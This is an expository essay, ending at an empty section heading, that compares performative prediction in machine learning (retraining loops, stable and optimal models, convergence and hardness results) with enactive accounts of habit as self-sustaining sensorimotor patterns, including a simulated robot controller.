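# Performative prediction and deployment feedback loops as closed sensorimotor circuits

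## What performative prediction and self-sustaining habits are

Performative prediction is a branch of machine-learning theory about predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. Standard examples are recommender systems, credit scores and traffic forecasts. Enactivism is a family of positions in the philosophy of mind that treat perceiving and thinking as activities of living bodies engaged with their surroundings, and some enactive philosophers take habit to be a basic unit of mental life. Both fields study loops that return to the same result. In performative prediction, a model comes out of retraining unchanged. In enactive writing on habit, repeating a pattern of behaviour maintains the mechanism that produces it. The question is whether a model that retraining leaves unchanged is also a self-sustaining pattern, or only the fixed point of a calculation that people run from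 outside.

### A platform that predicts watch time

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a platform that predicts how long a visitor will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Prominent display lengthens watch time, so a high prediction partly causes the long watch time that the platform later logs. The platform then trains a new model on the log and deploys it. This repeating cycle of deployment, response, logging and retraining is a deployment feedback loop.

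Performativity is the influence of a deployed prediction on the outcome it predicts. The word comes from the philosophy of language, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains. Someone who says "I apologize" is making an apology, not describing one. Performativity can also make a prediction false. If a navigation service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up.

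Hardt writes the average watch time of a video as the sum of two parts. One is a stable signal, which does not depend on the deployed model and might represent the video's quality. The other is the deployed prediction multiplied by a coefficient, the feedback strength. Suppose a video's stable signal is 4 minutes and the feedback strength is 0.5. If the platform deploys a prediction of 10 minutes, visitors watch for 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 9 minutes on average. The platform retrains on the log, and the new model predicts 9. Visitors now watch for 8.5 minutes, so the next model predicts 8.5, and later predictions fall to 8.25, 8.125 and so on towards 8. A prediction of 8 leads to 4 + 4 = 8 minutes of watching, so retraining no longer changes it. At that point the model looks perfectly accurate in the log, and the platform's engineers cannot tell from the log that half of the 8 minutes came from their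 own prediction.

The general form of this comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which founded the field when it first appeared in 2020. Its main device is the distribution map, a function that assigns to each model the distribution of data that results from deploying it. In the example, the map is the rule that turned a prediction of 10 into 9 minutes of watching. For a real platform, the map would cover every video and every visitor, and the engineers don't know it. They can only deploy a model and look at the data that results. The basic version of the map also has no memory, and Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the environment therefore responds to each model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This is a strong simplification for viewers who have spent years on the same site.

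With the map in hand, a stable point is easy to define. Write θ for the parameters of a model, D(θ) for the data that deploying it brings about, and ℓ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss on its own data:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The data stay fixed in this formula while the search runs over rival models. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss once its own effect on the data counts too, so there the data change with every candidate:

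$$\theta_{PO} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A stable model is not always optimal, as Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin. In simplified form, the chance of heads is one half, plus a fixed bias, plus some fraction of the amount by which the model's predicted chance of heads exceeds one half. If the bias and the fraction are both 0.2, their formulas give a stable model that predicts heads with a probability of 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, while the coin lands heads only about 77% of the time. It is less accurate about the chance of heads but has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, call this way of lowering the loss steering,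 which they distinguish from learning. A platform that steers pushes its viewers towards behaviour that is easier to forecast, but retraining on logged data only checks a model against the data it has already brought about, so they compare stable points to echo chambers.

### Forecasts that alter their outcomes

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a forecast published with authority changes economic activity and so invalidates itself. The sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his example, a sound bank fails in 1932 because enough depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. Predictions about the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, have no effect on its orbit, he notes. He mentions the self-defeating forecast only in a footnote, as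 the "suicidal prophecy".

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, found a partial answer to Morgenstern. Suppose the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. A plot of the outcome against the forecast that causes it then runs unbroken from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecast at that point still comes true after publication. The 8 minutes in the watch-time example is such a point.

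Coming true is a weak standard for a prediction, though. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always find predictions that match the outcomes they influence, however strong or erratic the influence, and then constructs a case in which such predictions explain none of the variation in outcomes. The sociologist Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, counts a process as a self-fulfilling prophecy only if the people involved also mistake the causal order. The depositors think their fear reflected the state of the bank, when in fact it ruined the bank. An engineer who takes eight logged minutes as proof of a video's appeal makes the same mistake. To test whether a belief affects an outcome, Biggs asks whether the outcome would change if the belief changed and everything else stayed the same. Experiments can test this directly,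 and he cites one in which listeners were more likely to download a song from a website if they believed that other users liked it.

Perdomo and colleagues added machine learning in 2020. In their setting, a model makes predictions about many individuals and becomes accurate through retraining, which they describe as "a natural equilibrating dynamic rather than a nuisance". They proved that retraining reaches a stable point when, among other conditions, the data respond weakly enough to the model. Outside such conditions, a stable model may not exist. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that this can happen when people act on a cut-off, for example when physicians treat every patient above a certain predicted risk, although a random mixture of several models can still be stable.

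### Looking before crossing the road

Looking before crossing the road is an example from the enactive side. Someone at the kerb turns their head, which changes what they see, and what they see guides whether they step out, wait, or look again. This is a sensorimotor loop, a cycle in which an agent's movement changes what it senses and what it senses guides its movement. A slower loop surrounds this one. Every crossing strengthens whatever in the nervous system produces the head turn, so at the next kerb the person turns their head with hardly a thought.

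The slower loop is what makes this a habit in the enactive sense. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, use a working definition that Xabier Barandiaran had proposed in 2008. A habit, on this definition, is "a self-sustaining pattern of sensorimotor coordination", and it forms when the stability of a way of acting and the stability of the mechanism that generates it become dynamically coupled. The person goes on looking because the mechanism is in place, and the mechanism stays in place because the person goes on looking. Egbert and Barandiaran add that repetition reinforces the pattern. They contrast this with the thinner notion that psychology inherited from behaviourism, on which a habit is just a correlation between a stimulus and a response, with no account of what keeps the correlation going. Their comparison is a trail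 across a meadow: walkers wear down the grass, and the worn grass draws more walkers. (They also built a simulated robot whose controller works like the grass.)

This definition draws on an enactive account of living things, which Evan Thompson sets out in *The Enactive Approach*. To test for closure, an observer disturbs one process and watches which others stop. If stopping A also stops B, then B depends on A. A set of processes is closed when each one depends on another member of the set and has another member that depends on it. In a living cell, for instance, the membrane holds the reacting chemicals together, and the reactions produce the parts that repair the membrane. A closed set can still depend on things outside it, as a plant depends on sunlight but does nothing to keep the sun shining.

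Closure alone is an easy condition to meet. Thompson's counterexample is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell sets its state by a rule about its neighbours. When the grid reaches equilibrium, each cell's state depends on the others' and helps to fix them. These dependencies form a closed network, but nobody would call it self-maintaining in any interesting way. Thompson therefore adds precariousness, meaning that a process in the network must stop or run down without the network's support. The membrane is precarious because it falls apart without repair. The habit of looking is plausibly precarious too, if a disposition fades when it goes unused for long enough.

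A system that has to keep itself going can fail, and a viability condition is a limit beyond which it can no longer continue, such as a lack of nutrients for a cell or, for the habit, too few roads to cross. On the enactive view, this possibility of failure is also the source of norms, the standards by which a system's states or acts count as better or worse for that system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* attributes to enactivists the claim that organisms generate their own norms through the activity of staying alive. Thompson's example is a bacterium that swims towards sucrose and away from heavy metals. Sucrose is good for the bacterium because of how the bacterium maintains itself, without any designer having to decide so.

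### Two readings of a stable model

When the platform promotes a video, it changes what the log will contain, much as turning the head changes what the eyes receive, and the log then shapes what the platform promotes next. The model's parameters correspond to the worn grass. At 8 minutes, the viewers' behaviour keeps producing the same model and the model keeps producing the same behaviour, which is close to Barandiaran's definition. However, no published work appears to apply the enactive criteria to performative prediction, so this comparison is an inference from the two sets of definitions, not an established result.

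It supports two rival readings. On one, a stable model is part of a self-sustaining organization. Nobody at the platform chose the figure of 8 minutes, which emerged as the model and the viewers influenced each other. The viewers change too. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a study built on a field experiment, describes recommender systems as loops in which the output shapes users' behaviour, which then becomes training data. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that training on users who have already seen recommendations makes their behaviour more alike without making them better off, and that under some conditions users drift towards the recommended content. If tastes adjust to the model while the model adjusts to tastes, the result looks less like the answer to a problem that someone set in advance.

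On the rival reading, a stable model is only the equilibrium of an optimization run from outside. The platform's engineers chose the loss function and the set of permitted models in the definition above, and they run the minimization on their own schedule and for their own purposes. Perdomo and colleagues introduce stability as desirable from the decision-maker's point of view, and *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* likewise characterizes the field as solving the learner's problem of choosing a good predictor given the feedback. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, enactivists distinguish living systems from machines driven only by external instructions, and a scheduled retraining job looks very much like such a machine. Thompson's cellular automaton is another reason for caution, because a stable point offers the kind of mutual dependence at equilibrium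 that he considers trivial.

Four tests bear on the choice between these readings, and a loop could pass some of them and fail others.

For the loop to have closure, deployment, viewing, logging and retraining would each have to depend on another process in the loop and help to enable another. Thompson means this in the strict sense that stopping one process makes the next one stop, so merely influencing the next process is not enough.

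A stable point is externally supported if it fades once the stable signal is removed, and self-supported if it persists without that signal. On the platform, the predicted 8 minutes would be self-supported if the prediction persisted even if the video had no appeal of its own.

Viability concerns how a system can fail. A cell can die, and the limits within which it lives follow from how it maintains itself. A deployment loop can also stop, but it may stop because retraining no longer settles, viewers have left, or the company has cancelled the project, and only some of these would be limits of the loop itself.

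The remaining test is whether the loop has a standard of its own. The platform can rank 8 minutes of watch time above 7 because its managers want more watch time, and the training procedure can rank one model above another because the engineers gave it a loss function. A norm in the enactive sense requires that some states be better or worse for the loop itself, as sucrose is good for the bacterium, regardless of what the managers and engineers want.

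## When repeated retraining settles on a stable model

All four tests require a loop that has settled, and some loops never settle. Whether one does depends partly on how viewers, borrowers or drivers respond to the model, and partly on engineers' choices, such as the loss function and the range of permitted models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining must converge under certain conditions. Later work, up to 2026, has relaxed those conditions and studied what happens when they don't hold.

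### Performative risk and the retraining map

Perdomo and colleagues score a model by its average loss on the data that it brings about, and they call this score the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. Retraining instead minimizes the loss on fixed data, those that the current model θ_t has brought about:

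$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

The retraining map G maps each deployed model to its successor, and a model is performatively stable if G maps it to itself. In this idealized form, the engineers know the whole distribution D(θ_t), so there is no sampling error.

Engineers can check whether a model is stable far more easily than whether it is optimal. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, engineers only have to check whether minimizing the loss on the data produced by deploying the model returns the same model. To confirm that a model is optimal, they would have to compare it with every other permitted model, each on the data its own deployment would produce.

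### The biased coin, round by round

In its full form, the coin example has two kinds of coin, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true chance of heads is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the base effect, the bias a coin has whatever the model predicts, and ε is the performative effect. If μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, a coin marked 1 lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.1θ.

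The first model has θ = 0 and predicts a 50% chance of heads, but the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so retraining gives θ = 0.2. This model predicts 70%, which raises the true chance to 72%, so the next model has θ = 0.22. The one after that has θ = 0.222, and the sequence approaches 0.2/0.9, or about 0.2222. Each round computes μ + εθ from the last θ, and the limit is μ/(1 − ε).

The performative risk of the coin is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. There the model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 72.5% of the time. The risk at this optimum is 0.2000, only slightly below the 0.2006 at the stable point. Retraining repeatedly from the optimum would move θ to 0.225, then 0.2225, and soon back near the stable value of 0.2222.

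When retraining starts from 0, the distance to the stable point is 0.2222 at first, 0.0222 after one round and 0.0022 after two. The distance shrinks tenfold each round because the performative effect has strength 0.1. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues generalizes this pattern.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem needs one condition on how people respond and two on the loss. The condition on people is a bound on sensitivity:

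$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance. If we picture two distributions as heaps of earth, W₁ is the least work, measured as amount times distance, needed to reshape one into the other. A sensitivity of ε means moving the parameters by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most ε in W₁. For the coin, the sensitivity is 0.1.

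Strong convexity, with constant γ, requires the loss to curve upwards at least as sharply as a parabola of curvature γ:

$$\ell(z;\theta) \ge \ell(z;\theta') + \nabla\ell(z;\theta')^{\top}(\theta-\theta') + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert^2$$

A strongly convex loss has a single minimum, and its slope grows steadily with distance from that minimum. Joint smoothness with constant β means that the slope changes by at most β when the parameters move by one unit, and by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.

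If the sensitivity ε is below γ/β, the theorem states, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. The reason is an inequality about any two models and their successors:

$$\lVert G(\theta)-G(\theta')\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

The proof is roughly as follows. Let d be the distance between G(θ) and G(θ′), the models produced by retraining once from θ and once from θ′. G(θ′) has the lowest average loss on the data from θ′, so the slope there is zero (assuming it lies inside the permitted range). Replacing those data with the data from θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖, so by smoothness the slope at G(θ′) changes by at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. But on the new data the minimum is at G(θ), a distance d away, so by strong convexity the slope at G(θ′) is at least γd. Hence γd ≤ βε‖θ − θ′‖, which rearranges to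 d ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖. If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor, so by Banach's fixed-point theorem there is exactly one fixed point and repeated retraining converges to it.

For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the theorem gives a shrinking factor of 0.1, which matches the observed one. In the watch-time example, the squared loss again makes γ and β equal, so the feedback strength of 0.5 halves the distance from 8 minutes in each round. A factor of 0.1 cuts the distance a hundredfold in two rounds, while a factor of 0.9 takes 44 rounds to do the same.

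In practice, engineers retrain on finite samples. Perdomo and colleagues extend the theorem to this case and show that if the sensitivity is below half the earlier limit, the models end up close to the stable point and stay there. The number of samples their bound requires grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record, so the bound offers little practical assurance to a platform that logs hundreds of variables.

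### Loops that do not settle

Perdomo and colleagues also construct a loop with no stable model. The model is a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is the squared error. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Predicting 1 brings about the outcome 0, so retraining returns 0. Predicting 0 brings about the outcome 1, so retraining returns 1, and the model alternates between the two forever. The performative optimum is ½, which is off by ½.

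The cause is the jump at ½, where an arbitrarily small change in the model moves the outcome from 1 to 0, so no finite sensitivity exists. Cut-offs such as the physicians' risk threshold can produce such jumps. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold get extra help, and the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold.

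Repeated retraining can fail to settle even when feedback is weak if the loss has no curvature. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome y is εθ, and the loss is proportional to y times θ. The stable model is 0. If θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the best model is −1. If θ is negative, the outcome is negative and the best model is 1. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1 however small ε is, because without curvature the slightest change in the data can move the minimum from one end of the range to the other. A strongly convex loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness, can cause a similar oscillation.

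Retraining can also fail to settle when feedback is too strong. With the squared loss and an outcome of 1 + εθ, retraining turns θ into 1 + εθ, and the theorem guarantees convergence only for ε below 1. At ε = 1, each model is one unit higher than the last, and there is no stable model. At ε = 2, retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A stable model does exist at θ = −1, where the outcome is also −1, but retraining from any other starting point moves away from it.

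Retraining diverges in both examples only because the range of permitted models is unbounded. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists at any finite sensitivity if that range is closed and bounded and the loss is convex and continuous. Suppose the engineers restrict θ to values between −10 and 10 in the last example. Retraining now produces 1, 3, 7 and 10, then stays at 10, because the outcome there is 21 and 10 is the permitted model closest to 21. This model meets the definition of stability even though its prediction is off by 11 and only the engineers' limit stops θ from increasing further.

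Engineers can also make the loop settle by adding a penalty for large parameters to the loss, which is called regularization. With a penalty of 2θ², retraining turns θ into (1 + 2θ)/3 and converges to 1, where the outcome is 3. θ no longer diverges, but the model is wrong by 2, and the original stable point at −1 has disappeared. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria in this way.

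### The distance to the optimum

For small sensitivities, a stable model is also a nearly optimal one. If the loss is strongly convex and changes by at most L when a data point moves by one unit, Perdomo and colleagues show that every stable point and every performative optimum satisfy

$$\lVert\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \frac{2L\varepsilon}{\gamma}$$

For the coin with θ between 0 and 1, L is 2 and the bound is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.028, so the bound is correct but loose.

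The optimum can be much harder to find than the stable point. Even when all the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, the performative risk can be concave (hill-shaped), so that its minimum lies at the edge of the permitted range. Retraining still converges quickly, but the resulting model may not have low risk. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier constructions in which stable models even have the highest performative risk. The bound doesn't rule this out, since it guarantees that the stable point is close to the optimum only when ε is small relative to γ.

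### Simulated loan applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated bank. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of them from people who had defaulted, and treated these records as the whole population. The bank uses logistic regression on ten features to predict default. Applicants react by changing the three features they can influence: their use of credit lines, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifts these features by ε times the model's weights, in the direction that lowers the predicted risk. The shift does not change whether the applicant defaults. ε therefore sets the sensitivity directly, and a large ε means that the features are easy to change.

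Retraining settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity ε was small and diverged when it was large. In a version with only two features, the plotted path of the models ended near the performative optimum at low sensitivity and swung back and forth at high sensitivity.

The theorem covers only a small part of this. Perdomo and colleagues added a penalty term to make the loss strongly convex. With their constants, γ is about 0.054 and β is at least 2, so the guarantee applies only when the sensitivity ε is below about 0.027. Of the values they tried, only 0.01 qualifies. They also ran repeated gradient descent, in which the bank takes a single corrective step on the new data instead of retraining fully. It converged more slowly, again for small values of ε. None of those values met the stricter condition they had proved for it. The proven conditions were stricter than necessary in this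 simulation, since loops also settled outside them.

However, the applicants follow a formula that the researchers wrote, so the experiment tests the mathematics of retraining and gives no evidence about how sensitive real borrowers are to the model.

### Neural networks

The convergence theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoid this problem in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* by working with predictions instead of parameters. They argue that a model's predictions are what matter at deployment, so the data should depend on those and not on the weights. The loss is also usually convex in the predictions. Squared error, for example, is a parabola in the prediction, however complicated the network.

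Their sensitivity condition compares the data from two models with the χ² divergence, which sums the squared differences in probability over all possible data points, each relative to its probability under one of the models. This divergence may be at most ε times the average squared difference between the two models' predictions. Two more constants enter the result. M is the steepest slope of the loss, and C limits, roughly, how much rarer any kind of case can become after deployment. Retraining then shrinks the distance between two models' predictions by a factor of at most

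$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{\gamma}$$

where γ now measures curvature in the prediction. If the factor is below 1, and if the average of any two permitted prediction functions is also permitted, retraining converges to a unique stable model. Networks of a fixed size generally fail this averaging condition. For them the guarantee is weaker. With the squared error, and with twice the factor still below 1, the models converge to a neighbourhood of a stable solution, and the neighbourhood is smaller the better the network can approximate arbitrary functions.

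This result requires a stronger assumption about how people respond to the model. The χ² divergence is infinite if one model produces cases that could never occur under another. Applicants like those in the earlier simulation, who move to new feature values that depend on the model's weights, violate the condition. The assumption cannot simply be dropped. For any ε, Mofakhami and colleagues construct a loop that satisfies the same conditions with the earth mover's distance in place of the χ² divergence, yet still oscillates between two models.

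They tested the result on the same credit data, with a two-layer network and a different kind of reaction. The simulated bank rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and a rejected applicant returns with the changeable features of another person chosen at random. Retraining behaved as the theory predicts for δ = 0.7 and 0.9. They explain that the stable network relies less on the changeable features because, after the swapping, these are poor predictors of default.

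The guarantee for networks requires a δ above two thirds, so every applicant, however creditworthy, has more than a two-in-three chance of rejection. At δ = 0.9, everyone's chance is between 90% and 100%. Deployment then changes the data a great deal, but different models change them in nearly the same way, and sensitivity measures only how the data differ between models. The guarantee does extend to neural networks, but this test covers only a loop in which the choice of model has little effect on the data.

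### Searching beyond the limit

When feedback is too strong for the theorem, retraining may fail to find a stable model even if one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues examined whether a better algorithm could find it. They write ρ for εβ/γ, so the convergence theorem covers every ρ below 1. They prove that just above 1, finding an approximately stable model becomes PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but one that may be very hard to find. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Computer scientists know no efficient algorithm for PPAD-complete problems, the hardest in the class, and think it unlikely that one exists.

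The proof encodes a hard fixed-point problem in the population's response to a model. It starts with any continuous map T for which it is difficult to find a point with T(x) = x. The loss is squared, so retraining returns the population's average response, and the population responds to a model x with (1 − λ)x + λT(x), a small step from x towards T(x). The stable models are then exactly the points that T leaves unchanged. If λ is tiny, ρ is barely above 1. Finding a stable model remains hard even if the response is a linear function of the model plus a constant.

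Suppose an algorithm searches for a stable model by proposing one model at a time and learning what retraining on the resulting data would return. On a real platform, each of these trials would be a deployment. For some populations, any such algorithm needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even to find a rough approximation.

Efficient algorithms still exist in a narrow band just above 1, whose width depends on the precision required. The hardness results are also worst-case results about populations designed to be difficult. For strategic classification in its usual form, where applicants adapt their features at a fixed cost, it remains open how hard it is to find a stable model, and Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that it may be easier.

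### Stability of a mixture

Farina and Perdomo avoid the hardness results by changing what has to be stable. They allow the engineers to keep many models and to draw one at random for each person. People respond to the model that the draw assigns to them. A mixture μ of models is stable up to an error e if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \le \min_{\theta'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta') + e$$

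In words, no single model would do better, by more than e, on the data that the whole mixture brings about.

Their theorem obtains such a mixture from an algorithm with low regret, a standard measure in online learning. Suppose an algorithm deploys models θ₁ to θ_T in turn and observes one data point after each. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight on the same data points. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret per round goes to zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that a mixture giving equal weight to all T models is stable, on average over the random data, up to an error of regret divided by T. This guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the last model or to a single model with averaged parameters.

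The proof compares the algorithm's expected loss in each round with that of any fixed rival model. The average gap has two parts. The first is the average gap on the observed data points, which is at most regret divided by T. The second is the difference between the expected and observed gaps, which averages out to zero because each data point is a fresh draw from the distribution that the current model produces. The argument makes no assumption about how people respond, since regret bounds hold even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the model. It therefore allows responses that jump at a cut-off. It also applies to the ordinary squared error of a linear model, which earlier theorems did not cover because a single data point does not determine all the parameters.

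In the alternating example, Farina and Perdomo have the engineers retrain on all outcomes so far instead of only the latest, so each model is the average of past outcomes. Starting from 1, the models are 1, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, converging to ½. The outcomes still alternate between 0 and 1, because half the models in the mixture are at or above ½ and bring about a 0, while the other half are below ½ and bring about a 1. The best single prediction for equal numbers of 0s and 1s is ½, but ½ is not stable on its own because deploying it for everyone brings about only 0s.

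The result also holds when several platforms influence the same people. Earlier conditions for stability became harder to meet with each additional platform, and four platforms with a ρ of 0.5 each would fail them. Under the new theorem, it is enough for every platform to run a no-regret algorithm. The stable object is then a mixture over the combinations of models that the platforms deployed at the same time. Farina and Perdomo also treat populations that remember earlier models, using a weaker notion of a stable sequence.

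The claim that the theorem explains why common learning procedures do not produce runaway feedback loops is too strong. The theorem requires a bounded loss, the regret bounds require a bounded range of models, and a loop that reaches the edge of that range counts as stable. In the example where the outcome is 1 + 2θ and θ is limited to values between −10 and 10, retraining on all past outcomes from θ = 0 raises θ by 1 each round until it reaches 10 and stays there. After many rounds, nearly the whole mixture consists of the model θ = 10. No permitted model does better on the data that this model produces, yet its prediction is still wrong by 11.

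## How a habit keeps itself going in the enactive account

A habit in the enactive sense settles without a loss function, unlike a retraining loop, which settles by minimizing one that engineers chose. Enactive philosophers developed the idea of self-maintenance for living cells. Extending it to habits requires an argument, because a habit has no chemistry of its own. Barandiaran and his colleagues have made that philosophical argument and have also built simulated robots in which such habits form.

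### Beyond staying alive

Barandiaran's definition of habit dates from his doctoral thesis, *Mental life. A naturalized approach to the autonomy of cognitive agents* (2008). The phrase "mental life" is an analogy with the cell. On this view, a mind consists of patterns of behaviour that would fade if the person or animal stopped performing them.

A living cell's norms come from its need to survive, but survival determines little of what people and many animals do. A juggler who drops a ball has made a mistake, even though it does not threaten the juggler's metabolism. In the chapter *Sensorimotor agency* of *Sensorimotor Life*, Di Paolo, Buhrmann and Barandiaran (2017) argue that biological well-being cannot be the only basis of agency, because interests beyond survival guide many activities of animals with rich sensorimotor lives. They therefore treat an agent as an organized network of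 sensorimotor schemes.

A sensorimotor scheme is a coordinated pattern of moving and sensing, such as reaching for a cup. It depends on the body, especially the nervous system, and on sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways sensations change when the body moves. For example, the cup looks larger as the head approaches it, and the fingers meet resistance when they close around it.

Schemes also depend on one another. A cook reaches for the salt without looking, stirs, tastes, and reaches again. Tasting gives the cook a reason to reach for the salt, and reaching without looking leaves the eyes free for the pan. If the cook stopped tasting, the practised reach would probably fade from lack of use. *Sensorimotor agency* describes an agent as a network of such schemes, which are precarious but stabilize each other. The agent's own acts make it a distinct agent, so it is not something separate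 from the schemes.

The argument for norms starts from this precariousness. A scheme fades unless someone performs it, and people can perform it only where their bodies and surroundings allow. Some circumstances therefore let the scheme continue and others let it die out, depending on how the scheme works. Suppose a cook reaches for the salt in a friend's kitchen and finds nothing there because it is kept on a different shelf. The reach has failed by a standard that belongs to the cook's own way of cooking. The cook can get the schemes working together again by moving the salt or learning the new shelf. On this view, norms come from the conditions under which the network of schemes holds together.

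A sceptic can reply that the cook wanted to season the soup, and that this purpose explains the failure without self-maintaining schemes. Examples from human life can't answer this objection, because people always have such purposes. A robot that nobody has given a purpose is a better test.

### A memory made of nodes

Egbert and Barandiaran built such a robot in simulation. Its controller, which they call an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, has no reward signal and no model of neurons. Movements leave a mark on the medium, as walking leaves a trail in grass ("deformable"), and repeated movements strengthen that mark ("iterant").

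The trail runs through an abstract space with one axis, scaled from 0 to 1, for each sensor and motor. A single point in this sensorimotor space gives the state of all sensors and motors at one moment. For a robot with one light sensor and one motor, the space is a square. As the robot moves, the point traces a path through the square, and the controller records the path as a series of nodes. Each node stores a sensorimotor state, the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and a weight, which starts at 0. The controller adds a node only where existing nodes are sparse or have low weights.

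The weight w of a node then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -1 + 10\,d$$

where d is the nearness of the robot's current state to the stored one. Nearness is 1 when the two coincide and drops steeply with the distance r between them:

$$d = \frac{2}{1+e^{1000\,r^2}}$$

Nearness is 0.80 when the robot's state is 0.02 away from a node's stored state, and below 0.0001 when it is 0.1 away. Every node loses one unit of weight per unit of time and gains up to ten when the robot's state is nearby. Loss and gain cancel when nearness is 0.1, at a distance of about 0.054. A node therefore keeps its weight only if nearness averages at least 0.1 over time. The robot can just maintain a node by spending a tenth of its time exactly at the stored state and the rest far away.

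The nodes also steer the robot. Each one contributes the change in motor speed that it recorded, so the robot tends to repeat what it did in that state before. It also contributes a pull towards the stored state, which brings the robot back when it has strayed. The controller averages these contributions and gives more influence to nodes that are nearer and heavier. The factor for weight is

$$\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.0025\,w}}$$

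The formula gives a new node an influence of 1, which approaches 2 with constant use and 0 with neglect. A node that the robot never revisits therefore loses half its influence in about 440 units of time. New nodes start to steer the robot only after 10 units, because otherwise the most recent movements would always outweigh the older ones.

The controller sets only the motors. The sensors' next readings depend on where the movement has taken the robot relative to the light, so every loop passes through the environment.

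In the 2014 model's weighted average, a faded node has less influence than fresher nodes nearby. But if it has no neighbours, its weight cancels out, and it steers the robot as strongly as a new node would. Old behaviour therefore disappears when newer behaviour replaces it, not simply because time has passed.

### Recovering an oscillation

In the first experiment, the robot moves along a line with a lamp at position 0. When the robot is at position x, its sensor reads 1/(1 + x²), and its motor sets its velocity. The robot starts at −2.5. For 20 units of time, a training program drives the motor with the signal ½cos(t/2), which makes the robot oscillate between −3.5 and −1.5. Then the controller takes over, and the robot keeps oscillating at about the same distance from the lamp, with a similar amplitude and frequency. At time 35, Egbert and Barandiaran move it back to its starting point,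 which puts it in an unfamiliar sensorimotor state. It soon returns to the same oscillation.

The experiment shows that nodes can store a movement and restore it after a disturbance, but it is too short to show much about self-maintenance. After 35 units of time, a node that the robot had never revisited would still have about 96% of its influence.

Some behaviours cannot be trained into this controller. For example, a robot cannot be trained to swing widely for ten seconds and then narrowly for ten seconds, because nothing in its sensors or motors marks the moment to switch, so the nodes cannot record it. The environment also limits what is trainable. Egbert and Barandiaran expect that a moving lamp, or no lamp at all, would allow a different set of stable patterns.

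### Seeking and avoiding the light

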